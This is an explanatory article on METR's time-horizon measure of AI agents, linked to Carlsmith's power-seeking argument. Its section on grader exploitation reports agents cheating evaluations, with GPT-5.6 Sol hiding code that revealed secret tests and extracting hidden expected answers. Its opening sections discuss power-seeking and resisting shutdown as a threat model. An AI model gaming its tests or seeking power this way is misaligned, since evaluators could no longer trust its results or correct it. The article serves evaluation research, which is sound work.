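# Completable task length as a measure of agentic planning capability

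## What the power-seeking argument requires of an AI agent

Completable task length measures what AI agents can do by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for the same work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in its current form in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a collection of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and estimated each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

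Some prominent readers think this trend reflects more than task completion. In slides from 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio lists "Planning / autonomy / agency" among the main gaps between present systems and human-level AI, and gives METR's seven-month doubling as the rate at which the gap is closing. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes the tasks behind the trend as "planning tasks". That description matters because one of the main arguments that AI could end in catastrophe applies only to systems that plan. But METR measured task completion, and to judge whether planning grew along with it, one first needs to know what kind of planning the argument is about.

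### The argument and its three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
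2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, collectively more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
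6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain coming true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised the estimate to above 10%.

The power-seeking argument rests on the claim that money, computing power, influence and protection from being switched off help with almost any objective. A system that chooses its actions by their consequences may therefore have a reason to acquire them, whatever its final goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

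The argument applies to systems with the three properties in the first premise. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

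### Agentic planning

Task length might measure the remaining property, agentic planning. Carlsmith defines a system as engaging in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". Carlsmith regards this as close to plain agency, but prefers to stress planning because people talk loosely about trying. For example, people can easily say that a microwave is trying to warm food, though they would find it odd to call this planning.

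The definition has four parts, and they can come apart:

- *An objective*: some outcome, or some set of criteria for outcomes, that the system's choices serve.
- *A model of the world*: a representation of which actions lead to which results.
- *A plan*: one or more actions that the system selects because, according to the model, they lead to results that score well by the objective.
- *Execution*: the system takes those actions.

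Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner. It would have to choose its output to promote some objective of its own, and a good business plan is no evidence that it did. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't qualify either, because nothing they do resembles using a model to pick an outcome. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves, easily qualifies, although it plans only within the game.

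AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play. Even so, Carlsmith thought it was an open question whether AlphaStar represents the long-term consequences of its moves and acts in light of them. Its long, competent performance did not settle whether it was planning.

Carlsmith's argument requires little of an agent's internal workings. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. An AI system need not think as a person does or use a particular planning algorithm. It only needs to fit the pattern above closely enough that one can predict its behaviour from its goals and beliefs. It need not maximise expected utility, plan in every situation, learn after deployment or hold goals that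 are simple, long-term or stable. It can have an objective only for the duration of a task. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify. Carlsmith also does not assume that observers can easily tell whether a given system is planning, which is reasonable in a philosophical argument but a problem for anyone who wants to measure planning.

Carlsmith sets more demanding conditions in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. The system must be able to plan, and planning must actually drive its behaviour, since a system can have the ability without using it. The system must also be coherent enough over time to carry out what it chose, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. The plans it considers must include ones that involve seizing power. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to both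 acquire power and use it. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from hacking into extra computers. Finally, seeking power must look better to the system than its best alternative, given the chance of failure and anything it is averse to doing along the way.

Carlsmith uses "adequate time horizon" for the condition that an agent cares about outcomes far enough in the future. METR uses "time horizon" differently, to describe how long a task an agent can complete. An agent could finish eight hours' worth of programming and be indifferent to everything that happens after its code passes the tests.

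In the essay, Carlsmith said that existing agents already meet some of these conditions, since they can plan, act on their plans, stay coherent and aim at outcomes "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to judge whether they consider power-seeking plans and how far ahead their concerns reach.

### Language-model agents

The systems that METR tests did not exist in a useful form when Carlsmith wrote the 2021 report. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, software that supplies tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and feeds the result back, and the model writes the next command. Kwa and colleagues treat the model and its scaffold together as the agent. This fits Carlsmith's account well enough, because Carlsmith describes a hypothetical company run by modules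 that plan agentically only in combination, with one to propose plans, one to predict earnings, one to check legality and one to hand out sub-tasks.

For example, one of METR's tasks requires such an agent to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The agent must infer the conversion rules from example files. The task's length is 56 minutes of human time. In a possible run, the model requests a list of the files, and the scaffold returns it. The model opens two of the examples, guesses the rules, writes a script and runs it. The output differs from the example in one field, so the model revises its guess, changes the script and runs it again. When the outputs match, it submits, and a program scores the result.

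In that run, the instructions supplied an objective, the guessed rules are a small model of how the files behave, and the commands carried out actions. It is unclear whether the agent also had a plan, the fourth part of agentic planning. It may have worked out the whole sequence before it touched a file, or it may have just chosen the next sensible step a dozen times, and it would get the same score either way.

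### Why length became a candidate measure

Before METR's paper, Richard Ngo proposed measuring AI against human time in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), as a replacement for the all-or-nothing notion of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as founding a startup, writing a large piece of software and making scientific discoveries. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

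The proposal rests on a guess that longer tasks are harder for an AI even when they require no extra knowledge. Ngo held that staying coherent over time is very hard for both people and machines, and that language models drift further from their training data the longer an episode lasts. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and more calendar time.

Ngo distinguished writing plans from pursuing them. The post predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world in many domains, but that the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". Ngo added that written plans don't get anyone very far, since the best ones often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. If that is right, long tasks would test an agent most on executing, the second half of Carlsmith's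 phrase.

A commenter under the post objected that describing a task as a month long is too coarse. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the sensor work requires building a web of new concepts from scratch, which the commenter thought language models would never manage. Ngo agreed that AI would not learn to do all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would learn to do them closer together than one would otherwise expect. The objection also weighs against any single number for task length, including METR's.

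METR took up the idea for practical reasons. In early 2025, AI systems beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's announcement of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains the mismatch much as Ngo would, saying that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Length also gives very different tasks a shared scale, or a "common currency" as Toby Ord puts it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). For example, fixing a bug in a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about one. METR's version is much narrower than Ngo's, though, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while a time horizon records success half the time on a set of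 mostly software tasks.

### What "length" counts

A time horizon is measured in human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), defines it as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. When the best measured horizon was nearly five hours, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted around 45 seconds, according to an Anthropic study quoted by Latent Space. Most of those stretches were presumably small requests, so the two figures don't conflict.

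Task length also differs from the number of steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people because they often write a program in one go instead of piece by piece, and they have less to look up. A task that takes a person an hour may therefore take an agent only a few commands. Work can also take many hours without being long in METR's sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks that cannot easily be split up this way. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

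That requirement makes task length a closer measure of planning, but it still doesn't measure the depth of the plan, meaning how far ahead the agent works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. Debugging of this kind requires memory and persistence, but an agent might get through hours of it without looking more than one fix ahead. A chess program can search many moves deep to choose a move that a person would make in a minute, yet ranking tasks by human time would put the debugging far above the chess move.

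There are still decent reasons to expect planning to increase with task length. Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is so useful in complex and unfamiliar environments that many of the tasks people want to automate will require it, or at least benefit substantially from it. If so, agents that complete longer tasks are probably doing more planning. But Carlsmith also cautions against relying on this inference. People have often reasoned that an AI that performs a task must have whatever ability humans use to perform it, and his impression is that the record of such claims is "quite poor". Evidence is therefore needed on whether agents with longer time horizons are doing more of the planning that the power-seeking argument requires or are completing longer tasks by some other means.

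## How task length is measured in human time

To produce a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues chose tasks, timed people, ran agents, scored the runs and fitted a curve. Their choices at each step affect what the final number means. Critics have mostly attacked how they timed people.

### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
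|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password from four file names |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor (8 hours) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations |

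HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Each task has written instructions, a program that scores the answer, and usually some starting files. Similar tasks, such as building crosswords of different sizes, form a family. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning research problems, where a better score is nearly always possible.

METR wrote the SWAA questions to extend the trend back to 2019. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, and GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so only very short tasks could be used to compare these early models. METR wrote the questions before seeing any AI attempt them, then dropped 5 of the first 71 that more than one person had failed.

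Every task had to be scorable by a program and solvable by an agent typing commands. No task requires a mouse or involves another person or agent, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. These restrictions make it practical to run the suite thousands of times, but they also make the tasks tidier than most real work. The suite mostly tests how well agents pursue a given objective, because an agent with precise instructions and a fixed test of success rarely has to work out what to aim for.

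### Timing people

The people who set the task lengths are called baseliners. For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended a university ranked among the world's top 100. *Against the METR graph*, by the policy writer Nathan Witkin, quotes further details from the HCAST paper. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus, and the fastest person on each task received a larger one. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating.

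A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts distort it less and because it predicts AI performance better. According to METR, ordinary averages would have raised the figures by about 25%.

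The other two sources required different methods. METR staff timed the SWAA questions with a web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much for a two-second task. On RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so the task length is fixed at eight hours. The human results determine the pass mark instead, which is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be somewhat high.

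METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on SWAA, but in only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR calculated task lengths from only the successful attempts. If one of three engineers finished a task in three hours and the other two gave up after six, METR would record a three-hour task, although a typical engineer would probably need longer.

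Kwa and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and some seem to have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues accept that the rule makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, on which often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves, as if they were an AI agent. It was about an hour and a half, although one might expect around eight hours, since METR paid people for up to that long per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low for the same reasons.

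For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time, so researchers estimated the length from informal test runs and similar tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The strongest agents can already do most of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on estimated lengths, which matter more now than they did for the original suite.

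### Running and scoring the agents

METR gives agents the same tools it gives the baseliners. In the original study, most agents ran in a simple scaffold that let the model run Python code and command-line instructions until it submitted an answer or used up its budget. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, because an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

METR then converts every result into a pass or a fail. Many tasks already have only two outcomes. On tasks with graded scores, the agent must reach a threshold that represents human performance, which on HCAST is the same target the baseliners were given. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way to the threshold still fails. This makes a large difference for some agents. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour with pass-or-fail scoring and nearly two hours with partial credit, though Kwa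 and colleagues think the second figure overstates its ability.

### Fitting the curve

To turn the passes and fails into a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the task length changes the odds of success by the same factor whether the increase is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most probable.

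Suppose an agent attempts four tasks eight times each, with these invented results:

| Task length | Successes in 8 runs | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 75% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 0% | 2% |

The best fit is *h* = 32 minutes and *b* ≈ 1.37. For the 16-minute task, log₂ 32 − log₂ 16 = 5 − 4 = 1, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^−1.37), or about 80%. The agent's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, so it can be 32 minutes even though none of the four tasks takes 32 minutes.

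METR adapted this method from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. METR instead bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, so one agent's horizon doesn't depend on how other agents performed. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

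An agent's results on very easy tasks can have a surprisingly large effect on its horizon. Suppose a stronger agent attempts the same four tasks and succeeds 8, 8, 7 and 5 times out of 8. Its fitted horizon is a little under six hours. If it had failed just one of its runs on the four-minute task, its horizon would have been about 19 hours, because the failure flattens the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

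Real horizons are calculated from many more tasks, so the effect is smaller but still present. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A mistaken term in METR's calculation had also made all the curves too shallow. METR corrected it in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

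These errors are smaller than the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks in the suite. METR estimates that uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together.

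METR's suite had few tasks of the lengths needed to measure the best agents. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that the best agents reached in 2025. A reply on METR's behalf under another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, called the shortage of long tasks a "real problem". By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

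### What an hour of task length stands for

A time horizon measures neither how long an agent can run nor how much of an employee's day it can replace. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length. METR adds that most jobs, unlike its tasks, involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. The eight hours are also how long the work takes a newcomer, since METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelancers, who know the field but not the project.

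Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

To see how much familiarity matters, the researchers took problems from one of METR's own code repositories, recorded how long the staff who maintain it needed to fix each one, and gave the same problems to outside contractors. A maintainer took 5 minutes to fix a program that crashed because a folder was missing, and a contractor took 81. Another problem required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. On the four problems with times for both groups, contractors took between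 5 and 18 times as long, and maintainers gave their work less than full marks on two of them.

The three AI models METR tested on these problems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. No model succeeded in adding the comments in about 30 runs, although the job took a maintainer five minutes. Four comparisons from a single repository can't establish a general ratio, but they make it hard to interpret a time horizon as the time an experienced employee would need.

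The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. This complicates the use of task length as a sign of planning. A task may take a person hours because it requires a long chain of dependent decisions, or because the person has to learn things a language model already knows from training. Both add to the task's length, but only the first requires much planning.

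### Objections to the human baseline

In an early critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis admired the tasks themselves. One they singled out requires code that processes payments and catches duplicates that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and people took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it.

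Marcus and Davis objected mainly that human time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty. For instance, the time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They thought one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 got half of each right. In that case, the four-minute horizon that METR's graph gave GPT-4 would reflect the choice of tasks more than GPT-4's ability. They also objected that software might be unlike other fields, and that METR's blog and social media posts had left out the careful qualifications in its paper.

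METR's rule against tasks that many people could split up deals with the word-counting example, but the broader point still holds, and METR largely accepts it. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a field, a set of tasks and a group of people. Kwa, writing for METR, also mentions a result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should reflect how long it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

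Within METR's own suite, though, AI models' average success rates fall steadily as tasks take humans longer, and the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, without METR's assumption that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, perhaps partly because of the time baseliners spent reading instructions on short tasks. Elsewhere, METR's assumption held fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So human time is less arbitrary than Marcus and Davis suggest, but equal distances on METR's graph don't always represent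 equal progress.

Tasks of similar length can still vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain most of that difference.

Witkin thinks the human times are so poor that the graph "cannot be saved". METR had about three successful timings per task, from people in its own professional circle, and Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from this group to software engineers, let alone to humans. Hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly, since only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. The baseliners also lacked the expertise of people who do such work for a living. METR calculated its confidence intervals as if the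 human times were exact, so the intervals leave out what may be the largest source of error.

The criticism about expertise is correct, and METR agrees that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. The effect of hourly pay is harder to judge. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors who gave up too early, not ones who deliberately worked slowly, but METR discarded the attempts of those who gave up, so the remaining times could still be slow. Discarding failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter, and METR has not measured the net effect of these opposing biases.

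METR has since estimated the random error that Witkin said was missing. It found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the strongest agents by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as large as 60% or no reduction at all.

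Witkin also argues that many HCAST tasks have solutions on the public internet, which models may have memorised in training. METR partly tested this objection by recalculating horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that it had made public. Most horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6's, which fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of the model's high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Witkin counts many more tasks as exposed than METR does, so the test doesn't fully resolve the objection.

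Defenders of METR often argue that errors in the human times don't matter much for the trend. If every task is half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. A specialist might save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one, in which case METR has overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones and exaggerated the growth.

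That could well be true, but only an enormous error could account for all the growth. Horizons rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly 12 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks tenfold and the shortest not at all, more than 8 doublings would remain, and each would have taken about 40% longer. Witkin's objection is stronger against claims about recent years, when all the growth was among the longer tasks. Kwa reports a similar warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

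### Whether the scaffold changes the result

METR tests a model together with its scaffold, so a poor scaffold could make a capable model look weak. METR's two usual scaffolds are fairly basic. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds deliberation before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the best one. Companies have put far more work into coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and many readers assumed these would do better.

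METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Claude Code over ReAct or for Codex over Triframe. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the first pair and GPT-5 in the second, then resampled the results many times. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result. One likely reason for the lack of advantage is that developers designed these products for a person who checks in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

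In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of under an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, though the two sets of tasks differed slightly.

The comparisons also provide a little evidence about planning. Triframe produces an explicit strategy before each action and ReAct does not, but neither was consistently better. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. Written plans sometimes hindered the agent. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, judged at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of going back to try another approach.

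Research outside METR has also mostly found that scaffolds have modest effects on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, though some used up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark can outperform a general-purpose one. METR uses general scaffolds, so its horizons may understate what an agent could do with a scaffold tailored to the task.

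### Runs that exploit the grader

Because a program scores every task, an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people review them. METR normally counts confirmed cheating as failure.

An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for possible cheating, and METR's reviewers judged that 14 of them involved real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

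By June 2026, the measured horizon had come to depend mainly on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

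Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, and leaving it out discards evidence about long tasks, where evidence is scarcest. METR's standard rule, which counts the run as a failure, is also poorly suited to measuring planning. An agent that works out how the grader operates and finds a way to extract the answer may be pursuing an objective on the basis of a model of its surroundings, which is roughly what Carlsmith means by agentic planning.

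## How fast the measured task length has grown

The time horizon of the best public AI models rose from about two seconds in February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, to 27 hours in November 2026. That is an increase of nearly 50,000 times, or an average of one doubling every six months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was seven months, and its latest is 3.6 months. Progress probably sped up, but METR also changed its tasks twice during that period, and the first change by itself raised the measured growth rate.

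| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
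| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11 hours, with cheating counted as failure | – |
| Best public model | November 2026 | 27 hours | – |

The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged task suite. GPT-2's figure comes from the original suite and the figure in the last row comes from a third, so the rows are not strictly comparable. METR's March 2026 correction came after the Opus 4.5 figure and before the Opus 4.6 one.

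GPT-4o's measured task length was barely longer than that of GPT-4, released fourteen months earlier, and their confidence intervals overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months after GPT-4o, reached an hour. Trend lines that start in 2024 therefore begin just before a steep climb, which is one reason they give the shortest doubling times.

### How the January 2026 suite changed the slope

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute, and re-estimated the completable task length for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

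When METR changed its task suite, the measured horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, though the models themselves had not changed. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, or 4.7 doublings in 29 months. On the new suite, it was 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. Based on those two models alone, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9.

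METR's own fits use more models, but they moved in the same direction:

| Models released since | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figures since 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not test again.

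METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it never had a rigid rule for choosing them. The change of software mattered less. On the same old tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, and they largely cancel out.

The starting date affects the doubling time more than the choice of suite does. On the January suite, counting from 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern in the older data, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either growth sped up around 2024 or it had been speeding up slightly all along. Short windows contain few models, though, so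 one unusually good or bad result near either end can greatly change the slope of the fitted line.

Difficulty also rises unevenly along METR's scale, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it is roughly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of their growth in task length was easier than it looks on a chart. The flat range can't explain the growth since early 2025, all of which was above 30 minutes.

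Errors in the human times probably don't explain the trend either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few timings, and tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good evidence that bad timings didn't create the trend. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

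### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's horizon to estimate it well, including many that the agent fails. The best models now succeed at most of the suite, so their success curves cross 50% near or beyond the length of its longest tasks, where there is little data to estimate the horizon.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and an agent's odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of length, which is close to the slope for real models. If the agent succeeds at 12 of 20 such tasks, its horizon is about 26 hours. With 14 successes it would be 43 hours, and with 16 it would be 82. Four more successes triple the estimate, and the suite has no 40-hour tasks to test which estimate is right. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and the slope is uncertain too.

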